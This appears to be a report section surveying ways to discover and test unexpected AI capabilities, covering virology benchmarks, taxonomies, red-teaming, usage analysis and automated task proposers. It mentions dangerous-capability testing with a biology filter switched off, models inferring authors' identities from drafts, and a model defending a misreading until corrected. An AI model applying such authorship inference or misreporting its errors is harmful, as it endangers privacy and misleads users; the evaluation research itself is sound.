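OpenAI's surveillance tests of CLIP started from a harm its researchers already feared. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is a more developed example of this approach. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it to measure practical knowledge of virology laboratory work, which can help people do beneficial or dangerous research. The original test has 322 questions. Many are about why an experiment went wrong, and some require an image to answer. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

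Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider this biology benchmark much more informative than two other common ones. Its questions often depend on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but seldom write down, and its designers tried to avoid questions whose answers were on the internet.

Each question in the current edition lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and none of the others. With n statements there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible selections, so a random selection is right about 7% of the time for four statements and 0.1% for ten. A knowledgeable person who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time will get the whole question right only 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time.

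That helps explain why expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

The highest score in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is 56.4%, for GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Reflection AI used only the 107 questions that need no image, out of 279 in a revised edition, so the result isn't directly comparable with the GPT-5.5 score and doesn't measure how well GLM-5.2 reads laboratory images.

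Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a benchmark is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions don't test manual skill or access to a laboratory. In a trial by Reflection AI, 20 people without a science background each had five hours to plan a difficult virology project with the help of one of two models. Both models had beaten the experts by about 30 points on the text questions, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The trial was too small for a firm conclusion, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

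Anyone testing for dangerous knowledge also has to decide how to score refusals. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a companion test about human pathogens, but SecureBio found that it did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have hidden what the model knew, but dropping them may overstate it if the model refused the harder questions.

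Working back from a harm is a good way to design a rigorous test for a serious concern. SecureBio has also reused the format in neighbouring areas, which is easier than starting again. But a virology test can only produce a surprising score in virology, so it won't reveal that the same model can recognise birdsong.

### Filling in a taxonomy

A broader approach is to list the categories of task first and then write tasks for each one. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *MEGA-Bench*, did this for models that take in images and video:

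1. They drafted the top two levels of a tree, drawing on existing benchmarks. The first level had broad uses such as perception and planning, and the second had narrower ones such as understanding documents.
2. They held a brainstorming session to add examples under each second-level branch, then divided the branches among 16 annotators.
3. Each annotator was to write 20 tasks, with at least 15 examples per task where possible. Annotators could add or delete branches as they went.
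4. The organisers looked for gaps in the tree, held another session to propose new branches, and asked for at least 30 more tasks from each annotator.
5. They ran three leading models on the tasks. If the models scored almost full marks, the annotators reworked the task. If the models scored almost zero, reviewers looked for mistakes and removed the task only if it was faulty.

The last rule helps people find new capabilities because a valid task that every model fails today may be the first to show that a later model has improved.

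The finished benchmark has 505 tasks, including tracking a car across several cameras, estimating an animal's pose and planning a hand of bridge. It has about 8,200 examples, or 16 per task. If a model gets half of a task's examples right, the 95% interval is roughly ±24 points. This precision is enough to notice a surprising strength, but a targeted test would need more examples.

Chen and colleagues' claim that the tasks cover "(almost) the entire multimodal capability space" is hard to accept. The seven input formats they list include photographs, documents, screens and videos, but not audio, so the pouring test would not fit in the tree. Every output format is a kind of text, such as numbers, code or coordinates, which leaves out everything researchers later found Veo 3 could do by generating video.

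There is also no total to compare the 505 tasks with. They would fill at most 2.3% of the invented 21,600-cell grid in the first section, and a different grid would give a different percentage. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science, electronics, biostatistics or finance, and most had worked on AI benchmarks before. Nurses, mechanics and piano teachers would probably have come up with different categories of task.

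The claim is more reasonable as a comparison with earlier benchmarks. *MEGA-Bench* covers an unusually wide range of visual tasks, and its annotators could add branches to the draft tree, so the draft did not limit them completely.

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) organises its benchmark by type of data. Its 893 prompts cover text, images, audio, video and documents as both inputs and outputs, with up to three types on each side. The model has to work out which types of output the user wants. For example, someone who asks the model to talk them through an omelette recipe while they cook needs audio.

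The main score measures only whether the model returns the right types of output. For each prompt,

presence score = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the returned types that the prompt called for, and R is the share of the called-for types that the model returned. If a user asks for a cookie recipe and a tutorial video and gets only text, P is 1, R is ½ and the score is 0.67. A written answer to the omelette request scores zero.

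The five models' scores, averaged over all the prompts and multiplied by 100, ranged from 15.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.9 for GPT-5.4. The scores were low partly because of how companies had set up the models. When Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, the models produced 71% of the expected outputs in gradable form.

Listing the combinations made gaps in earlier tests easy to see. Patel and colleagues found that almost every recent release report they examined left at least one type of data out of its benchmarks, and that none included a test of the choice of output type.

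Their benchmark has gaps too. Choosing one, two or three types out of five gives 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 possible inputs and the same number of possible outputs, or 625 pairings. In 400 of these, the input and the output each have more than one type. Only 78 prompts cover such pairings, so at least 322 of the 400 have no prompt. Even a pairing with several prompts may include untested abilities, as a single cell of the grid can.

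### Giving outside experts early access

A developer can let outsiders try a model before release and see what they find. When the testers are looking for faults and dangers, the industry calls this red-teaming. The developer has to choose the testers but can let them decide what to try.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision)* system card describes both ordinary early use and testing by outside experts, who examined the model's limitations and risks. Early users included Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people. OpenAI expected new capabilities to come from combining text and vision. For example, a model might read a photographed recipe and rewrite it for twelve guests, which neither a reading test nor a cooking quiz would measure. The image abilities OpenAI examined before release included geolocation.

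For GPT-4o, which can also listen and speak, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports a larger effort with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them. This variety is useful for a voice model because an ability or a fault may appear in one language or accent but not in another. The testers had access to the model at different stages of development. OpenAI used their exploration to look for new risks, then built structured measurements for those it identified. Starting early leaves time to turn a strange observation into a test before release.

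SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, with OpenAI's external filter for biological content switched off. Besides running its fixed tests, it had three biologists with doctorates talk to the models for about 22 hours in total.

In one conversation, a biologist described a set of samples and a research aim, and the model proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. The study was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. It then correctly interpreted two figures from the study. The model also once misread a paper and defended its mistake until the expert pointed it out, a weakness that a list of short questions might have missed.

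Twenty-two hours of testing can easily miss a rare ability. Suppose the experts sent 220 prompts, and one prompt in a thousand would reveal a certain ability. If the prompts were a random sample, the chance of seeing the ability at least once would be 1 − 0.999²²⁰, or about 20%. A million users sending one prompt each would see it about a thousand times. Experts do better than this in their own field because they know what to try, but they may do worse outside it, where three biologists, for example, would be unlikely to discover that a model can date antique furniture.

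### Exploring without a fixed task

Some researchers want testers to spend much more time with models in open-ended settings. Their best example of what this can reveal is the ability to infer who wrote a text. In one anecdote, a researcher was using the base version of GPT-4 (before OpenAI trained it to act as a chat assistant) to help with his writing. The model identified him from his draft, and a character it was simulating kept insisting that the text was his. In another, a programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two attempts it produced a link to her drafts with her name in it.

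Supporters of open-ended exploration argue that ordinary tests would probably miss these inferences. Most tests give a chat assistant a specified task, but the inferences appeared when a base model was freely continuing someone's text. Developers also train assistants not to make things up, which can make them less likely to offer a bold guess even when it would be right.

An overlooked ability could be harmful. A tester who thinks of phishing as building fake websites will test whether a model can build them, but may not test whether it can link a person's public writing to a private account, which could also help a scammer. Testers could design a good test for this once they had thought of it, so the hard part is noticing the possibility.

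The supporters see a trade-off between how much testers observe and how carefully they control the setting. They compare their approach to Jane Goodall's years of living among wild chimpanzees, which were more likely to reveal unexpected behaviour than a laboratory experiment. They think broad observation should get more of the effort because people still understand little about what models can do.

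The anecdotes have no controls. The programmer's draft might have mentioned a project that only she worked on, in which case the model could have named her without recognizing her style. We also don't know how many other writers tried the same thing and got a wrong name. Suppose 500 people give a model their drafts, and each works in a field so small that guessing a prominent member would be right 2% of the time. About ten of them would get the right name by guessing alone, and they would be the most likely to post about it.

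Microsoft's early exploration of GPT-4V had the same problem. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* reports that professionals confirmed a diagnosis the model proposed from a brain scan, and that the model wrote more detailed captions than the reference captions. The researchers usefully warned that existing benchmarks would understate its abilities. But the published examples were hand-picked and the model's behaviour was inconsistent, so readers couldn't tell how often it would get a scan right.

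The objection is a good reason not to treat an anecdote as a measurement, but exploration can still be useful. Testers could follow up the authorship stories with a fairly simple targeted test. They could collect unpublished passages from 200 willing authors, remove names and links, and ask the model who wrote each one. They could then repeat the test with paraphrases that keep the subject but change the style. If the model did equally well on the paraphrases, it would be guessing from the subject. They should also try a base model, if they can get one, because an assistant's refusal to guess would not show that it couldn't.

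Exploration can take many hours and produce nothing, which is one reason researchers have begun to hand it over to models.

### Reading how people use the model

A model's users try far more things than any team of testers could, and the company that runs the model has records of them. Reading those records raises privacy problems, and there are too many for people to read anyway. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for summarising them, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. It works as follows:

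1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A standard method called k-means sorts the answers into k groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
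4. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something much narrower.

To protect privacy further, the system drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. Anthropic skips both steps when it investigates misuse, and a small number of authorised staff can then trace results to accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that the protections are sufficient. Anthropic has acknowledged the general risk and is exploring further safeguards.

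The method costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations. It put 94% of 19,476 invented conversations, whose topics the researchers knew, in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Anthropic used Clio after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024. It had tested the model beforehand but thought it impossible to anticipate every risk. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped the company refine its safety measures, but they don't name any new ability found with Clio. They do describe uses found with it, such as running fantasy games, modelling traffic and producing search-engine spam from a network of automated accounts.

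People may use a model for something it does badly. A large group of conversations about identifying mushrooms would show that many people ask, but some of them may be getting dangerous answers. An analyst can have Claude judge whether each conversation went well, but the result then depends on Claude's judgement. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), about a trial in which three outside groups studied Claude conversations, warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations to check.

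In the trial, a Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. This is another finding about how people use models, but it could help testers decide which abilities to test carefully.

The biggest weakness of this kind of analysis is that it can miss rare uses. Suppose the system drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations, and one conversation in 100,000 involves a new ability. A sample of a million would contain about ten examples, too few to keep. The analyst would need about five million conversations, and even then the method might scatter the examples among other groups. New tricks usually start out rare, so analysts will often find them only after they spread. Clio can highlight fast-growing groups, and a similar tool would probably have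 picked up the geolocation craze of 2025 within days, though only after users had found the ability.

Developers also can't read conversations until the model has users, though these don't have to be the general public. OpenAI sampled the prompts of GPT-4V's early testers before its broad release. Third-party notes titled *Clio* describe Anthropic using Clio on conversations from the limited external-access program for Claude Mythos Preview, though Anthropic was studying the model's apparent emotions rather than its abilities. A few thousand early users would give a developer a head start, but rare abilities would be even harder to see with so few users.

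### Which methods can find something nobody has named?

Suppose a new model can tell how full a glass is from the sound of pouring, and nobody at the company has thought of this. Experts working back from harms would have no reason to look for it. A taxonomy might have a heading for everyday sounds, which would point an annotator to the right area, but the annotator would still have to think of pouring. *MEGA-Bench* left room for such ideas by letting annotators add branches, so a taxonomy can sometimes lead people to a task that nobody had named before.

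Early access, free exploration and usage records can all reveal an ability without anyone naming it first. A tester who is blind might ask the model to listen while they make tea because they want help. Someone playing with the audio input might discover the same ability by accident. If enough people later do the same, their requests might appear as a group in the usage records. In each case somebody still has to recognise that the result is unusual, and a tester who assumes that every voice assistant can do this will not report it.

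For abilities like this one, who tests the model early probably matters more than how long they spend, because a hundred specialists in AI risk could use it for a month without any of them pouring a drink next to the microphone.

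## Can a model propose capabilities to test without being told what to look for?

Exploring a model by hand is slow, but a language model can do similar exploration for a few hundred dollars. Lu, Hu and Clune built a system that does this with text (*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, 2025). A **proposer model** invents tasks and a **subject model** attempts them, and one model can play both roles. The proposer gets no list of abilities to look for, only instructions to invent varied tasks, especially ones that might reveal surprising strengths or failures. It produces **candidate tests**, meaning tests whose items and scoring nobody has validated yet.

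### The discovery loop

The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!" It then runs through these steps thousands of times:

1. **Show some history.** The proposer sees the code of an earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of other tasks, so that it can suggest something different.
2. **Write a task family.** The proposer writes a short Python program containing two related tasks, the instructions for the subject and a scoring rule that returns 0 or 1. If code can't check the answer, as with a short story, the program asks GPT-4o to judge it.
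3. **Reflect and revise.** For up to five rounds, the proposer sees how the subject did and looks for bugs, unclear instructions and unintended ways to pass. It can also adjust the difficulty.
4. **Filter for novelty.** The system turns a description of the task into a list of numbers and finds the five nearest tasks in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the new task is "interestingly new" compared with them.
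5. **Test repeatedly.** The subject reasons step by step and makes five attempts. A success rate of 60% counts as a pass. The archive keeps failures as well as successes.

At the end, software sorts the tasks into clusters. The proposer then picks out surprising results in each cluster and writes a report on the subject.

The description used in step 4 includes whether the subject passed, so a near-copy of an old task can count as new if the result was different. This is sensible because a small change that turns success into failure is worth knowing about.

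### What GPT-4o found when it tested itself

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. They fell into 25 clusters, including legal drafting, music and recipes. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 for each task in the archive. Lu and colleagues report a cost of roughly $0.10 per task because they also count discarded proposals.

GPT-4o passed about 89% of its own tasks under automated scoring. The rate was 55% for advanced mathematics and 100% for four clusters, including legal texts and recipes. It is hard to tell whether GPT-4o was really that good at legal drafting or whether its judge, also GPT-4o, graded too leniently.

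Lu and colleagues asked people with experience of chatbots to check a sample, and they considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated judge's verdicts on the answers agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 has the same formula as the presence score in *Modality Maturity Index*, but here P is the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed, and R is the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed. An ordinary F1 score can be high even for a useless judge. If people had passed 80% of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have scored 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89.

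The automated judge and the human raters agreed least on tasks that people rated very difficult. According to the raters, GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply as tasks got harder, but according to the judge it hardly changed. The judge therefore seems most lenient on hard tasks, where an impressive new ability would be most likely to show up. Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the raters, who had at most two minutes per task.

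The system was also poor at recognising which results mattered. When Lu and colleagues asked survey participants which results surprised them, the participants picked about 37%, far too many for surprise to be a useful filter. The researchers also asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it sometimes chose trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking. They chose the showcase examples by hand.

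### Rechecking the showcase

Several of the hand-picked examples do not hold up well.

One "surprising" success, which the scoring counted as correct, was GPT-4o's description of a solid object from three views. The front view was a square base, four units on each side, with a triangular top three units high. Taken literally, these measurements make the object 4 + 3 = 7 units tall. The side view gave a total height of five, so no object fits both views. GPT-4o described a square pyramid that was three units high from base to apex but had a total height of five. It also wrote that each triangular face was three units high, but on a pyramid three units high with a four-unit base, each face would be √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 units high.

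One of the showcase failures is doubtful too. GPT-4o was given "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." and had to reverse the word order, then capitalise each word, then replace "dog" with "cat". After the second step the sentence begins with "Dog.", so there is no lower-case "dog" left to replace. GPT-4o left the word as it was, as a case-sensitive search-and-replace would. Many people would have written "Cat." instead, but both answers are reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the model is unable to follow instructions.

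Lu and colleagues also highlight a "novel variant" of Einstein's riddle that they could not find online. The version in their appendix is almost word for word the zebra puzzle, a famous logic puzzle from the 1960s. GPT-4o gave the puzzle's standard answer, which it may have memorized.

The appendix also seems to mix up some tasks and answers. One task is to write a sentence in the constructed language Lojban, but the printed answer is about Ithkuil, a different constructed language. Another is to produce a code based on color words, but the printed answer uses animals. Each family contains two tasks, so the appendix probably pairs the instructions for one with the answer to the other. If so, the answer that Lu and colleagues present as a failure on the color code may not be a failure, because its animal words encode all 16 letters of the message correctly.

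Other examples are sound. GPT-4o started with 5, added 3, multiplied by 2, subtracted 4 and got 10 instead of 12. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, rotated a three-by-three grid incorrectly. GPT-4o proposed that task too, and its training data can't have described this weakness because the data ended before Llama 3 came out.

Somebody has to solve the task independently before seeing the model's answer, because asking people whether a task makes sense would not catch most of these problems. The second experts did this for the laboratory-image questions in *VIALS*. The checker should also look for earlier versions of the task, then write new variants to see whether the result holds.

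This matters because real discoveries are probably rare. Suppose that 13 of the 1,330 tasks reveal an unexpected ability, and that 5% of the others appear to do so because of a flawed task or a lenient judge. The system would then report 13 + 66 = 79 discoveries, of which only about one in six would be real. A person could check all 79 in about two weeks at an hour each, so the list can still be useful as long as its entries are treated as leads to check and not as results.

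### A fifth of the proposals were still new

About 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end of the run, compared with 27% overall. At the 20% rate, another 5,000 rounds would add about 1,000 tasks. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had not fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to see, and they often use the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose someone makes N independent draws, and item i comes up with probability p_i each time. The chance that item i is absent from all N draws and then appears in the next one is p_i(1 − p_i)^N. The expected share of the N draws made up of item i appearing exactly once is p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1), which is almost the same number. Adding these up over all items gives

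chance that the next draw is new ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / N

If 200 tasks came up only once in 1,000 independent proposals, the estimated chance that the next proposal would be new would be about 20%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known bound on the error of this estimate. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 proposals and about 7 for 5,000.

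The 20% in the GPT-4o run is a less rigorous figure. The proposer saw earlier tasks and had instructions not to repeat them, so its draws were not independent, which probably raised the novelty rate. The rate also depends on what GPT-4o classified as "interestingly new", and a stricter filter would have lowered it.

Even with a perfect estimate of the chance of a new task, we would not know how many tasks are left. A 20% chance could mean 100 undiscovered tasks that each come up 0.2% of the time, or 20,000 that each come up 0.001% of the time.

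Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tried to estimate how many items had not yet appeared in a model's answers, though they studied factual knowledge rather than abilities. They asked models to name mathematical theorems, repeating the same prompt up to 30,000 times. They checked the names against reference works, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each theorem came up. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189).

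Extrapolating that far is risky. The same method gave contradictory estimates for one small model, Mistral 7B. It estimated that the model encoded knowledge of 1,723 diseases affecting particular parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

The more serious limit is that all these estimates describe the proposer rather than the subject. If the proposer would never suggest listening to a glass being filled, that task has probability zero and doesn't affect the novelty rate. A rate of zero would show that this proposer, with this prompt, had no new tasks left to propose, but the subject could still have any number of untested abilities. When Lu and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times for 500 rounds, it produced similar spreads of tasks each time. They call this a stable "capability signature" of the subject, but it could equally reflect what GPT-4o tends to propose.

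### Starting from inputs that confuse the subject

A proposer can also work from evidence of how the subject behaves. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) did this with a system called MultiMon, which looked for faults in the part of CLIP that turns a caption into a vector. Many image generators of the time used that part to process their prompts.

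MultiMon's starting point is that two inputs with different meanings should not produce the same output. If CLIP gives nearly the same vector to "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", a generator relying on that vector will get at least one of the pictures wrong. Nobody has to supply a correct picture to detect the problem. The system works in three steps:

1. **Collect pairs.** It compares every pair of captions in a large collection. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP treats as most alike, out of those that a separate language encoder treats as different.
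2. **Find patterns.** GPT-4 reads the pairs and describes general types of failure, such as ignoring the word "not".
3. **Write new examples.** GPT-4 uses each description to write fresh pairs, which the system checks against CLIP.

MultiMon found 14 types of failure, including confusion about numbers, positions and who is doing what to whom. Tong and colleagues then had image generators draw each caption in 100 new pairs from MultiMon and 100 pairs from a version that had started with random captions. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which version each pair came from, found at least one wrong picture in 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others.

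When Tong and colleagues asked language models to list CLIP's failures without showing them the collected pairs, the models named only 2 of the 14. This is good evidence that a proposer can find much more when it can work from the subject's behaviour. But the captions also limited what it could find. It found CLIP's trouble with time from only one of the two collections, and its trouble with numbers from only the other.

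The image generators in that study are long out of date, but researchers have continued to automate the search for faults. In *FailureAtlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest sets of concepts that make an image generator fail. They reported over 247,000 groups of errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old open model, and linked the failures to concepts that were rare in its training data. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to write questions about pictures for another, and a third checks the answers. The first model is rewarded when the second makes a mistake, and it learns to write questions about small or inconspicuous objects. The method can work with any set of images, so nobody has to list the weaknesses in advance.

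These systems look for failures, while the abilities in this report are mostly unexpected successes. MultiMon's idea could perhaps be reversed to look for inputs that a model unexpectedly tells apart. For example, testers could play a model thousands of everyday sounds and sort its internal vectors into groups. If recordings of full and nearly empty glasses fell into different groups, a person or another model might identify the difference and suggest the pouring test. This would show only that the tested model registers the difference, so testers would still have to check whether it could use that difference to answer a question.

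### Choosing what to test next

Once a model has proposed a long list of capabilities, evaluators need to decide which to test first. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, did this with active learning, in which the results so far determine the next test.

OpenAI's o4-mini divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions. The system then used each capability's description to place it on a two-dimensional map, with similar topics close together. After testing two randomly chosen capabilities, it fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at every point on the map and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The system then tested the most informative capability, updated the map and repeated the process.

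Afkanpour and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which capability to test next. One picks the capability with the most uncertain prediction, and the other picks the one that would most reduce uncertainty across the full range of capabilities. On capabilities held back for checking, both reduced prediction errors at a similar pace, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

Evaluators looking for unexpected strengths might prefer a third rule, which Afkanpour and colleagues mention but did not test. It ranks each capability by

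predicted score + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. Suppose the map predicts 85% ± 5 points for one capability and 40% ± 20 for another. With κ = 2, the third rule gives them 95 and 80 and tests the first. A rule that only seeks uncertainty would test the second.

All of these rules assume that a model performs similarly on similar tasks, so they can miss an isolated ability. If the map has low scores all around an untested capability, it will confidently predict another low score there, and the test will rank near the bottom of the list. CLIP's skill at naming celebrities could easily have been missed this way, because CLIP did poorly at counting objects and judging distances. A simple precaution would be to choose some tests at random.

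In these experiments, the system could only choose among the 78 topics that o4-mini had named before the learning began. Afkanpour and colleagues say it could in future generate new capabilities as it learns, by picking a promising point on the map and turning that point back into a description.

The problems were fairly reliable. The researchers solved a sample of 180 themselves and found eight wrong solutions, seven of which the automated check had caught. The check also rejected 14 correct solutions, which matters little when problems are easy to replace, unless it mostly rejects the hard ones. Many problems for the same capability were very similar, so 100 of them gave less information than 100 independent ones would have.

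### Does a proposer share its subject's blind spots?

If the model proposing tasks and the model being tested have learned from much the same data, the proposer may not think of the tasks on which the tested model's performance would surprise people. It may also accept the tested model's mistakes because it would have made them itself.

There is plenty of evidence for the second problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

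Using several companies' models helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair has correlation r, averaging them is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. For the three models this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

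A model that writes a test may also favor itself. *Silencer* (2025) reports this bias in tests of mathematics and language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) separates the bias that comes from writing the test from the bias that comes from judging the answers, and warns that the two may compound when one model does both. In the run where GPT-4o tested itself, it wrote the tasks, decided which were new, attempted them and judged the free-form answers.

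There is less evidence on whether different models propose the same *tasks*, but it is more encouraging. When Lu and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the proposer and kept GPT-4o as the subject, 2,873 of the 5,000 proposals passed the novelty filter, more than twice as many as when GPT-4o was the proposer. Claude's proposals covered most of the same areas as GPT-4o's and added others, such as designing languages for imaginary species. The researchers therefore recommend using several proposers.

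The extra tasks may be less useful than one would expect from their number. Nine of Claude's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, such as quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. A story with a quantum theme may test much the same ability as any other story, and it is very hard to mark. The experiment also replaced GPT-4o in only one role. GPT-4o still judged novelty and free-form answers, so its blind spots could still matter there.

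Shared mistakes do less damage when evaluators collect ideas from models than when they take a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. Similarly, a task can go on a list of candidates even if only one model in 15 proposes it. Shared mistakes become a problem later if the same 15 models vote on which candidates to keep.

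Evaluators could measure how much a proposer misses, which the share of valid tasks and the novelty rate don't show, by using abilities that people discovered after its training data ended. They would describe the subject's inputs and outputs to the proposer, let it suggest tasks for a few thousand rounds and count how many of these abilities it found. If it found 20 out of 50, its hit rate would be 40%, give or take 14 points. The rate for all abilities would probably be lower, because the 50 would include only those that somebody had already thought of.

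## How much of the test can software build once the capability has been named?

Suppose a user notices that a model seems to hear how full a glass is. The developer still needs a test for the ability, and software can now write much of that test. This shortens the construction delay but not the discovery delay. In the invented 210-day example, the team spent 90 days building the test, so even software that built it instantly would have left a delay of 120 days.

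### Questions about objects the program placed itself

*Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) starts from material whose contents are already known. Its library holds 113,018 photographs, 9,848 videos and 1,996 3D models of objects. Each photograph and video comes with a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in it, their attributes and their relationships. Short programs called task generators turn this information into multiple-choice questions.

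For a counting question, the generator might start from a plan for two apples, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. It puts them in a scene with other objects, renders the picture with 3D graphics software, and fills in the template "How many apples are there in the image?" It then records 2 as the answer and adds some wrong options. Nobody has to label the picture, because the program put the apples there. Answers about real photographs are less certain because they depend on human annotations. If the annotators overlooked a telephone in the background, the program will count one too few.

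The 28 generators can produce over 750 million questions, or about 27 million each on average. The total therefore reflects many variations on a short list of abilities.

There are too many plans for any user to run them all. Someone who asks which colors of rotating chair GPT-4o recognises best needs only the plans that involve rotating chairs and colors. If there are still too many, the system runs a sample and predicts the scores for the rest from the plans, without generating their pictures. It can also use active learning to choose which questions to run, as Afkanpour and colleagues did with mathematical topics.

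When objects moved or rotated, GPT-4o had more trouble recognising furniture, food and plants than animals and vehicles. The model is long out of date, but a single score on a general benchmark would not have revealed a weakness like this.

The system can build questions only about things in its library, which has no sound and concentrates on perception. To build the pouring test, someone would first have to add recordings with measured fill levels. That is most of the work, and using a program to write "How full is the vessel?" for 200 items would save an hour or two. An image generator could supply pictures that the library lacks, but Zhang and colleagues left generators out because they could introduce errors into the test.

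### From a request to 200 questions

A newer system, BenchHarness, looks for the material itself. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once*, describe how it turns a request in ordinary language into a finished benchmark. One request is for a test of whether a model can understand a particular speaker when several people talk at once. The system gives a language model a series of jobs:

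1. **Split the request.** It breaks the request into one to three subtasks that it can test separately.
2. **Find material.** It searches existing datasets, inspects samples and drafts a plan for using each promising one. If it finds nothing suitable for a subtask, it goes back and revises the subtask.
3. **Set quotas.** It decides how many items to make from each dataset.
4. **Write the items.** For each sample, it considers two or three ideas, develops one, and writes the question and reference answer. Its tools can turn text into speech, overlap voices, add noise or music, and degrade images.
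5. **Review them.** A first review lists any faults, a repair step gets one chance to fix them, and a final review accepts or rejects the item.
6. **Make the test harder.** It gives the test to a model and studies the mistakes, ignoring any where the reference answer is doubtful. It then writes new items around the same confusions.

Other systems divide the work in a similar way. BenchAgents, for example, has separate agents for planning, writing, checking and evaluation, according to *Embodied-BenchClaw* (2026), which presents a later system for building tests of spatial skills.

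The second step could go wrong for the pouring test. If the datasets have no pouring sounds with known fill levels, the system has to change the subtask. It might switch to recognising that somebody is pouring a drink, because recordings for that are easier to find, but that is a different ability. The testers should therefore compare the finished subtasks with their original claim before they look at any scores.

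An earlier version of the paper, which called the system Benchmark Agent, shows how much the choice of material matters. The researchers removed the steps that check whether a dataset can be adapted and that score the resulting plans. For a benchmark combining text, images and sound, an automated judge's overall rating fell from 68.0 to 45.7 out of 100. For one about art images, the rating fell only from 72.2 to 71.0.

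### What people found when they checked the items

Using GPT-6.1 Sol, Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks of 200 items each. Seven combine images and text, five combine sound and text, and four use all three. None uses video, and all five of the sound benchmarks are about speech. Human reviewers passed nearly everything:

| What reviewers checked | Items checked | Average pass rate | Lowest benchmark |
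|---|---|---|---|
| The item uses the material supplied | 50 per benchmark | 99.1% | 96% |
| Solving it takes the requested ability | 50 per benchmark | 99.6% | 98% |
| The reference answer is correct | All 3,200 | 98.2% | 96% |

The last row means that reviewers rejected 59 of the 3,200 answers. That is a low error rate, but the reviewers may have accepted some of GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, because it both wrote the items and helped them check the answers.

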